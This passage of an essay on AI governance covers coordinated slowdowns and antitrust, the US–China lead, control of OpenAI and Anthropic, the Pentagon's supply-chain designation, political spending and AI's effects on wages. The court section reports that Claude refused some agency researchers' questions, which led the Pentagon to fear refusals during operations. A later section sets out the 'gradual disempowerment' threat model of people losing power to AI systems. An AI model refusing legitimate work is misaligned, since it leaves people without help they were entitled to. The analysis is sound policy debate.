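A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, and that legal uncertainty may deter companies from cooperating even in ways a court would allow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

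He describes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could extend the joint research law to limits on output, if developers link each limit to a specific danger and the limit is temporary, public and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as it did for information about cyberattacks in 2015.
- The FTC and the Justice Department could restore their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing them.
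- Developers could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would apply the law, a procedure called a business review.

A joint pause would be legally safest under the change to the joint research law. Companies can learn what the government intends to do from guidelines and business reviews, but private customers can still sue, as the subscribers did in September.

Opponents think an exemption would mainly protect the companies asking for it. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules and a coordinated slowdown would create a cartel that harms start-ups and open-weight developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) take a similar view in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the magazine's summary of their article calls the request "a ruse".

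Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose the leading developers score 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a smaller one scores 160. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the smaller developer is one year behind. If the agreement sets a ceiling of 174, the smaller developer can catch up in a year while the leaders wait. If it instead limits everyone to 7 points a year, the gap stays at 14 points, which is two years at the new rate. A ceiling on capability is much better for newcomers than a limit on everyone's rate of progress, if they can afford the safeguards needed to approach the ceiling.

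A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying a regulator rather than making a deal with each other. It would also cover companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace development. He wants developers to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

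### Would China overtake the United States?

Because American law can't slow developers in China, many people fear that Chinese companies would take the lead if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined this concern in December 2026. It concluded that the United States could slow down considerably and probably still stay ahead, even without an agreement with China.

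Chinese AI companies owe much of their progress to American ones. Some of it comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American ones have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for less. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in a bicycle race, where the rider behind saves energy because the rider in front blocks the wind.

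ChinaTalk estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The estimates come from two sources:

- Epoch AI compared the release dates of models with similar abilities and found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.
- The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, started from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.

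Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch AI observed. This is encouraging, but the distillation figure rests on little evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. ChinaTalk also estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American developers often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

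The institute's figures also show why American developers could give up a lot of computing power without losing the lead. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The table applies that rate to two cuts in computing power and gives the eventual lead under two assumptions about how much Chinese developers would still gain by following.

| Computing power US developers keep | Advantage over Chinese developers | Lead if following saves China nothing | Lead if following still saves 6.5 months | Lead if following still halves the gap |
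|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it, because a follower has less to copy when the leader is only slightly ahead. Even so, a large cut would use up half of the lead.

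Longer safety testing before release might narrow the American lead even less. If American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Both countries' public models would then arrive later, and the gap between them might barely change. American developers would still have the stronger models internally, so the delay wouldn't slow their internal progress, and Chinese spies could still try to steal those models.

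An earlier estimate was more favourable to the United States. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of about 14 to 29 months.

Several things could overturn ChinaTalk's conclusion:

- China could get more chips. If Chinese developers quadrupled their computing power through smuggling, foreign data centres or domestic production, the effect on the gap would be the same as if American developers gave up three-quarters of theirs.
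- The gap may already be smaller than seven months, since Epoch AI's recent average lag for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, is only four.
- Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Once that began, past trends in computing power would be a poor guide to who was ahead.
- Chinese developers could be better than expected at using scarce chips. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to the United States.

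American developers are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the protections hold, China should fall further behind, and American companies could slow down for longer without losing their lead. But delaying releases would then do less to hold back Chinese developers, because they would be learning less from each new model.

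The length of the slowdown matters most. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of America's seven-month lead over China, and only one American company accepted it. If all American progress stopped, Chinese developers working at their usual pace would catch up in about seven months, and they would probably take longer without new American models to follow. So fear of China is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a weak one against a six-week delay or a modest speed limit.

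### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A longer slowdown would probably need China's cooperation, but the Chinese state-run *Global Times* called the plan in Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while the United States slows down.

The two governments have started with the less ambitious goal of warning each other about accidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel wasn't yet working in mid-November, and officials still mostly contacted each other directly.

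Before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. Shared tests could eventually provide a common threshold. But an agreement to slow down would also require each country to check what the other was training, and in September Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

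## Who can overrule a developer?

An agreement to slow down matters most when a developer's leaders would rather continue, so someone else must be able to stop them. A board can dismiss the chief executive. Investors can withhold money, employees can leave and suppliers can cut off computing power. Courts and governments can give orders, and a government can stop buying from the developer and tell its contractors to do the same.

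A legal right to overrule a company's leaders isn't always enough, because other people have to go along with the decision, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

### How Sam Altman came back

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other investor could vote on who sat on the board.

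On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. They didn't need anyone's permission, but investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleague who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

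The board kept its legal authority throughout. But if it had held out, it might have been left with a few dozen staff and some ageing models, while Altman's team did the same research at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. For a director who wanted more caution, that could have been a worse outcome than reinstating Altman.

Microsoft's offer made employees' threat to resign believable, because they could go straight back to the same work. Amodei relies on competition for talent to spread good practices, but at OpenAI it helped employees defeat the only people who had the power to dismiss the chief executive.

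Safety may have had little to do with Altman's firing. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, but they told staff very little at the time. A board that could point to a failed safety test might persuade more employees to stay.

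### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would find more familiar. It proposed a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. SoftBank was leading a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so they could challenge the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. It also has powers that a shareholder of that size would not normally have:

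- It appoints all the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- Its safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

Two state officials with no money in OpenAI secured these terms because the company needed them not to object. Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

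The Foundation might still struggle to use its powers. Its board and the company's board have nearly the same members, so the directors would mostly be overruling themselves, and the staff could threaten to leave again. Fortune (2026) reports that the law professor Jesse Fried thinks the restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved. It also describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", which is that people appointed to guard a company's mission may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. OpenAI's board came close to this kind of failure in 2023.

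### Anthropic's controlling shares

Anthropic's prospectus divides control between its founders and a trust, using five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
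| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no four agree, its vote generally follows the split among Class A votes. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each about 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Including the Class F share, the seven can together cast about 61 percent.

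The trust's job is to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In its Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) description, the trust would begin with one of five directors and later choose three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office that October:

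- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, which published Gertz and Kilcrease's paper;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

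Suppose the board has seven seats, and the trust's directors want to delay a profitable model against Dario Amodei's wishes.

1. The trust chooses four directors, who can outvote the other three. They can order the delay or replace Amodei as chief executive, although the trust can't dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.
2. The founders' 50.1 percent doesn't let them vote out these four directors, because the trust elects and removes them.
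3. However, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees on their side, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

In a serious dispute, the result could therefore depend on the employees, as it did at OpenAI. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in such a dispute, but they could also threaten to leave.

A vacant seat can also deprive a trust of its majority on a board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the LessWrong user loops describes the board in early October, before the share offering. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust had no working majority.

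An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The prospectus discloses much more about who controls the company, but the trust could still lose a fight with the people it is supposed to check.

The founders' special share begins to lapse once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The final prospectus then sets a 450-day transition. The trust keeps its right to choose most of the directors and ordinary shareholders elect the rest, so a new investor who bought up the ordinary shares could choose only a minority of the board.

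Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to be careful. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's high offer even if they had distrusted him, whereas a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. But the law doesn't specify how much profit to give up for those interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two, so an outsider harmed by one of Anthropic's models can't use this rule against the company.

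### Employees and suppliers

Employees have also changed a developer's decisions without a formal vote. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The protest got results within months, but keeping them depended on later managers agreeing or later employees objecting.

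Suppliers of computing power could stop a developer faster than anyone else, since a model can't run without chips. PitchBook said it would lower one of its scores for Anthropic if the company's prospectus didn't include a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. A supplier that Anthropic can't easily replace has leverage over the company even without using it.

Long contracts can also limit what a developer does without anyone giving an order. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at November's rate of $81 billion a year. The payments are spread over time and Anthropic expects to grow, but a company with such large bills would find it very hard to stop selling new models for a year.

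### The Pentagon's demand

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The military wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asked the company to remove these exceptions, and it refused.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep its other contractors from using Claude in military work. This went much further than no longer buying from Anthropic, which any customer can do. The government normally reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

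The American military was still using Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. This weakens the claim that Claude was too risky for the military, though replacing software in the middle of a war can also be dangerous.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that estimate. The original contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the designation also affects sales to defence contractors.

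Thane Ruthenis had said he would think better of Anthropic if it lost the partnership at great cost and stayed at the frontier. Anthropic lost the partnership and is still at the frontier. Estimates differ on whether the cost was great, but Anthropic took the risk before anyone knew how large the cost would be.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and permanently blocked it. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company.

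On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces much of the difference between the two cases to the wording of the laws. The law in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will interfere with a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The majority therefore decided that a supplier doesn't need hostile intentions to be a risk.

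According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority gave particular weight to two episodes. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it wouldn't answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

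Parts of the majority's reasoning heavily favour the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon had skipped a required procedure before excluding the company, and the majority called this a harmless error. The majority also disagreed with Lin's view that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, and saw its action as a response to the company's refusal of a contract term.

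The judges could have ruled on narrower grounds. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that, after the ruling, the government could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of its operations. A developer that forbids some military uses of its model therefore risks losing more than the Pentagon's business.

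In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

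For now, one designation is blocked and the other is in force. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic hasn't changed its terms, and on 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on television that they still ruled out weapons development and battlefield management.

### What other developers did

OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic in late February. Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The Pentagon could therefore replace Anthropic, much as determinists would expect.

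OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and its limit on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the limit would relax too, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the Pentagon decided.

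Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of AI, but it helped make the terms of its AI contracts a public issue. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI amended its contract within days to add clearer language against surveillance of Americans. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court.

### Political spending

Developers also try to influence the governments that could overrule them. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that favours light regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups to support candidates for state office.

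Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

These sums are small compared with what a law could cost a developer. Suppose a bill would cause a delay that costs a developer $2 billion. Spending $125 million to defeat the bill is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of passage by more than 6.25 percentage points. If several developers faced the same delay, they could split the cost of the campaign, and an even smaller reduction would justify the spending. People who would be slightly safer under the law have much less reason to donate, because each gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

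Money doesn't guarantee political influence, however. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI despite opposition from parts of the industry.

### Does the stronger side always win?

If "power" includes anything that makes someone comply, no result could count against the slogan that only power matters. A company that loses in court, for example, has lost to a greater power. A more useful version of the slogan predicts that the side with more money or force gets its way whatever the rules are.

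The 2023 crisis fits that version well, because the rules supported OpenAI's board and it still lost to people who could take the company's value elsewhere. The 2025 restructuring fits it badly. Some of the richest investors in the world wanted an ordinary company, but charity law gave two state officials a say, and the nonprofit kept control. The investors still got most of what they wanted, including shares with uncapped profits.

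Lin's ruling is the clearest case of a law constraining a much stronger party. The Pentagon had to stop enforcing one of its designations against a company that accounts for a tiny share of its spending. Even the Pentagon's win under the other law depended partly on that law's wording, because Congress had written "any person" instead of "adversary". But the appeals court also excused the Pentagon from a procedure that the law required, which shows how far judges may defer to a government that cites national security.

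Intentions also mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI were close rivals with the same potential customer, yet Anthropic gave up the contract and OpenAI took it, so competition didn't decide what each company did. But competition did ensure that someone would take the contract, so Anthropic's leaders couldn't limit what the military could buy by controlling what their own company sold.

The power to overrule a developer can also make AI less safe. California and Delaware used this power to protect a committee that can stop a dangerous release, but the Pentagon used it to punish a company for keeping limits on autonomous weapons. A government that could enforce a slowdown would also have the power to demand that a developer remove its safeguards.

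## Do the gains reach most people?

An AI model can be safe and still benefit very few people, for example if companies use it to replace their staff and keep the savings. An unsafe model can also benefit many people, as when a developer gives away a model that helps both students and criminals.

### Falling prices and free access

Defenders of markets can point to a steep fall in prices. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (the pieces a model splits text into) in November 2022. By October 2024, the same quality cost 7 cents.

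Most of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 paid nothing. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research finding that nearly half of American workers had adopted AI. Open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the frontier, also let people use AI without a frontier developer's permission.

Competition is a large part of the reason. Suppose a customer would pay up to $10 for a contract summary that the leading model's developer can produce for $1. Without rivals, the developer could charge almost $10. Now suppose a rival's summary also costs $1 to produce and is worth $9 to the customer. The rival could cut its price to $1, which would leave the customer $8 better off. To match that deal, the leader can charge no more than $2.

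The leader's profit is then only $1, the extra value of its better summary. Once an open-weight model can write an equally good summary at the same cost, the price falls to about $1 and the customer keeps almost the whole benefit. If better chips then halve everyone's costs, competition passes that saving on to customers too.

### What low prices leave out

The customer in the example gets a good deal only because a second developer exists. Gertz and Kilcrease find meaningful concentration in both AI infrastructure and AI models, and think circular financing, such as Nvidia's investments in its own customers, could make it worse. They also warn that governments could lose power over an AI company that became too big to fail. In the race models, however, having fewer developers is mostly safer.

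Markets also respond to what people can pay, which may differ greatly from what they need. Suppose a developer has enough spare chips for one more project. An advertising firm offers $1 million to use them, while 100,000 poor families could together pay $500,000 for an AI tutor to teach their children. The developer would earn more from the advertising firm, even if the tutor would do far more good.

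Lower prices from AI may not make up for a lower wage either. If a household spends 5 percent of its income on things that AI makes 90 percent cheaper, its cost of living falls by 4.5 percent. If its income also falls by 10 percent, it can buy about 6 percent less than before. To make up the difference, AI would also have to make housing, food and other large expenses cheaper.

### How wages could fall in a richer economy

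In a poll cited by Gertz and Kilcrease, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7 percent expected it to increase them. Economists disagree, and many point out that earlier labour-saving inventions raised the demand for workers.

A standard formula shows how wages could fall while the economy grows. Let output be

*Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1−α)

where *K* is capital, such as buildings and machines, *L* is labour and α is capital's share of income. If employers compete for workers, the wage is

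*w* = (1 − α)(*K*/*L*)^α

Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so capital's share, α, is about 0.4. Suppose AI systems that can do any job increase the supply of labour tenfold, while capital stays the same. Output almost quadruples, but the wage falls by 60 percent. Human workers' share of output drops from 60 percent to 6 percent, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and AI.

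If capital also grew tenfold, the wage would return to its old level. But land can't grow this way, and AI systems might multiply faster than the buildings and machines they use. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, has written about both problems. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that he puts the chance of wages falling below what people need to survive at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. Barnett still favours full automation, so he must expect most people to live on something other than wages.

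### Young workers in exposed jobs

The Stanford payroll study provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether AI is already affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies, to follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

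Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs at these firms. Employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

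Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Base pay changed little, but the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Other causes could explain some or all of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Rates did start rising a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

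| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in young workers' employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

A slump in technology hiring doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

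Education matters most, but it is hard to interpret. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would have nothing to do with AI. But AI may also be especially good at replacing knowledge learned from books and lectures, in which case controlling for education would hide part of AI's effect.

The exposed occupations gained ground on the others early in the pandemic and then lost it. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal can't explain the further fall since then.

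A more serious problem is that a national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at smaller firms. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

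The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter AI-exposed jobs at larger American firms. It is weaker evidence about why, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. If it is, AI is so far hurting people at the start of their careers while experienced colleagues keep their jobs.

### Who gained from earlier machines

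In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes most people richer only if two conditions hold. The technology must make employers want more workers, for example by creating new kinds of work, and workers must have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Trade unions and the vote can supply that power, which Acemoglu and Johnson call countervailing power because it offsets the power of employers and owners.

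The main historical case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that early textile machines replaced skilled workers, who could do little to resist. Later, railways and new industries created many better jobs, and workers gained political power. Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, and strengthened the legal position of unions in 1871.

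Wages had begun to rise faster before most of these reforms, which weakens the political half of this explanation. Allen explains the change mainly through investment. Early factories needed more capital than the country had, so most of the gains went to profits. Once owners had reinvested enough of those profits, wages rose along with output. Another economic historian, Gregory Clark, estimates that wages started rising earlier than in Allen's figures.

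Allen's explanation fits the start of the rise better, but votes and unions may later have helped workers keep their share and win shorter hours. Both explanations depend on factories needing workers. A union can win higher pay by threatening to strike, and investment raises wages when each new machine needs someone to run it. Neither strikes nor investment would help workers much if AI could do the work alone.

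### If companies and states stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen then. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
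3. If AI does the work, people lose the second kind of influence and part of the first. They have less money to spend, and a strike no longer stops anything.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products. AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losing influence in one system makes it easier to lose it in others. A company that grows rich through automation can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation.
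6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and might even struggle to survive.

People could lose influence without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying its owner. Each company replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, through the same selection process that makes careful companies shrink. People might not notice the danger, because they could be getting richer while their influence declined. Later, they might have to compete with AI companies for land and energy, and prices could rise beyond what they could afford.

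Drago and Laine make a similar argument about governments. A state funded by taxes on its people's work has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, since educated and healthy people produce more, but a state funded by oil has much less reason to. Countries rich in natural resources often have worse governments and poorer people than their wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a state that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies.

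They think the effect would be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries. A government that sells oil also still needs human soldiers and officials, whereas AI could eventually replace them too.

Oil states don't all behave alike, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both countries' autocrats had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

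The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that autocrats in oil states spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine cite this finding but doubt that the threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, because such a government could stop a revolt before it began.

Drago and Laine also predicted in April 2025 that companies would first stop hiring junior staff and only later replace more senior people. The Stanford data fit the first step but show no sign of the later ones. The argument about governments depends on those later steps.

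### Could ownership and votes replace work?

People don't have to work to benefit from a rich economy. They could own shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, or vote for governments that tax those companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off.

Norway is the most hopeful example. It put its oil money into a public fund that by 2025 was worth over $300,000 for every citizen. At a return of 3 percent, that would pay each of them $9,000 a year. AI companies are still much too small for other countries to do the same. If all of Anthropic's shares were divided equally among 340 million Americans, each person would get about $5,300 worth at the price on the company's first day of trading, which would yield about $160 a year at the same return.

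If AI made the whole economy much larger, sharing the gains would be easy to afford. In the example where wages fell by 60 percent, a tax of about 10 percent on the income of the owners of capital and AI would make up for everything workers lost. But those owners might not let a government collect it.

Drago and Laine think the gains might not reach most people. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed war, revolution, the collapse of a state or a plague. They also expect countries that tax AI heavily to fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution makes people dependent on the state just when it stops needing them.

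Most retired people no longer work, yet democracies pay them pensions that politicians hesitate to cut, largely because retired people vote. This suggests that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and many voters expect to draw a pension one day.

Those who rely on ownership and votes to spread the gains must assume that elections will still decide who governs after most people have lost their economic power, and that governments can tax AI companies without driving them abroad. Norway already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil, and many countries have neither. Redistribution within a country also does nothing for foreigners, so an American basic income wouldn't help a call-centre worker in Kenya if AI replaced her.

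The pessimists have to assume more about technology, namely that AI will be able to do nearly all work, including that of soldiers and officials, cheaply enough that employers have no use for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. The pessimists must also assume that governments will follow their economic interests even where courts, elections and habits push the other way. Drago and Laine themselves note that countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil mostly did not become less democratic.

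Both sides have a reason to act early. Workers can still strike, and governments still need their taxes, so workers are in a better position to demand shares in AI companies, or a tax on those companies, than they would be if AI replaced them.
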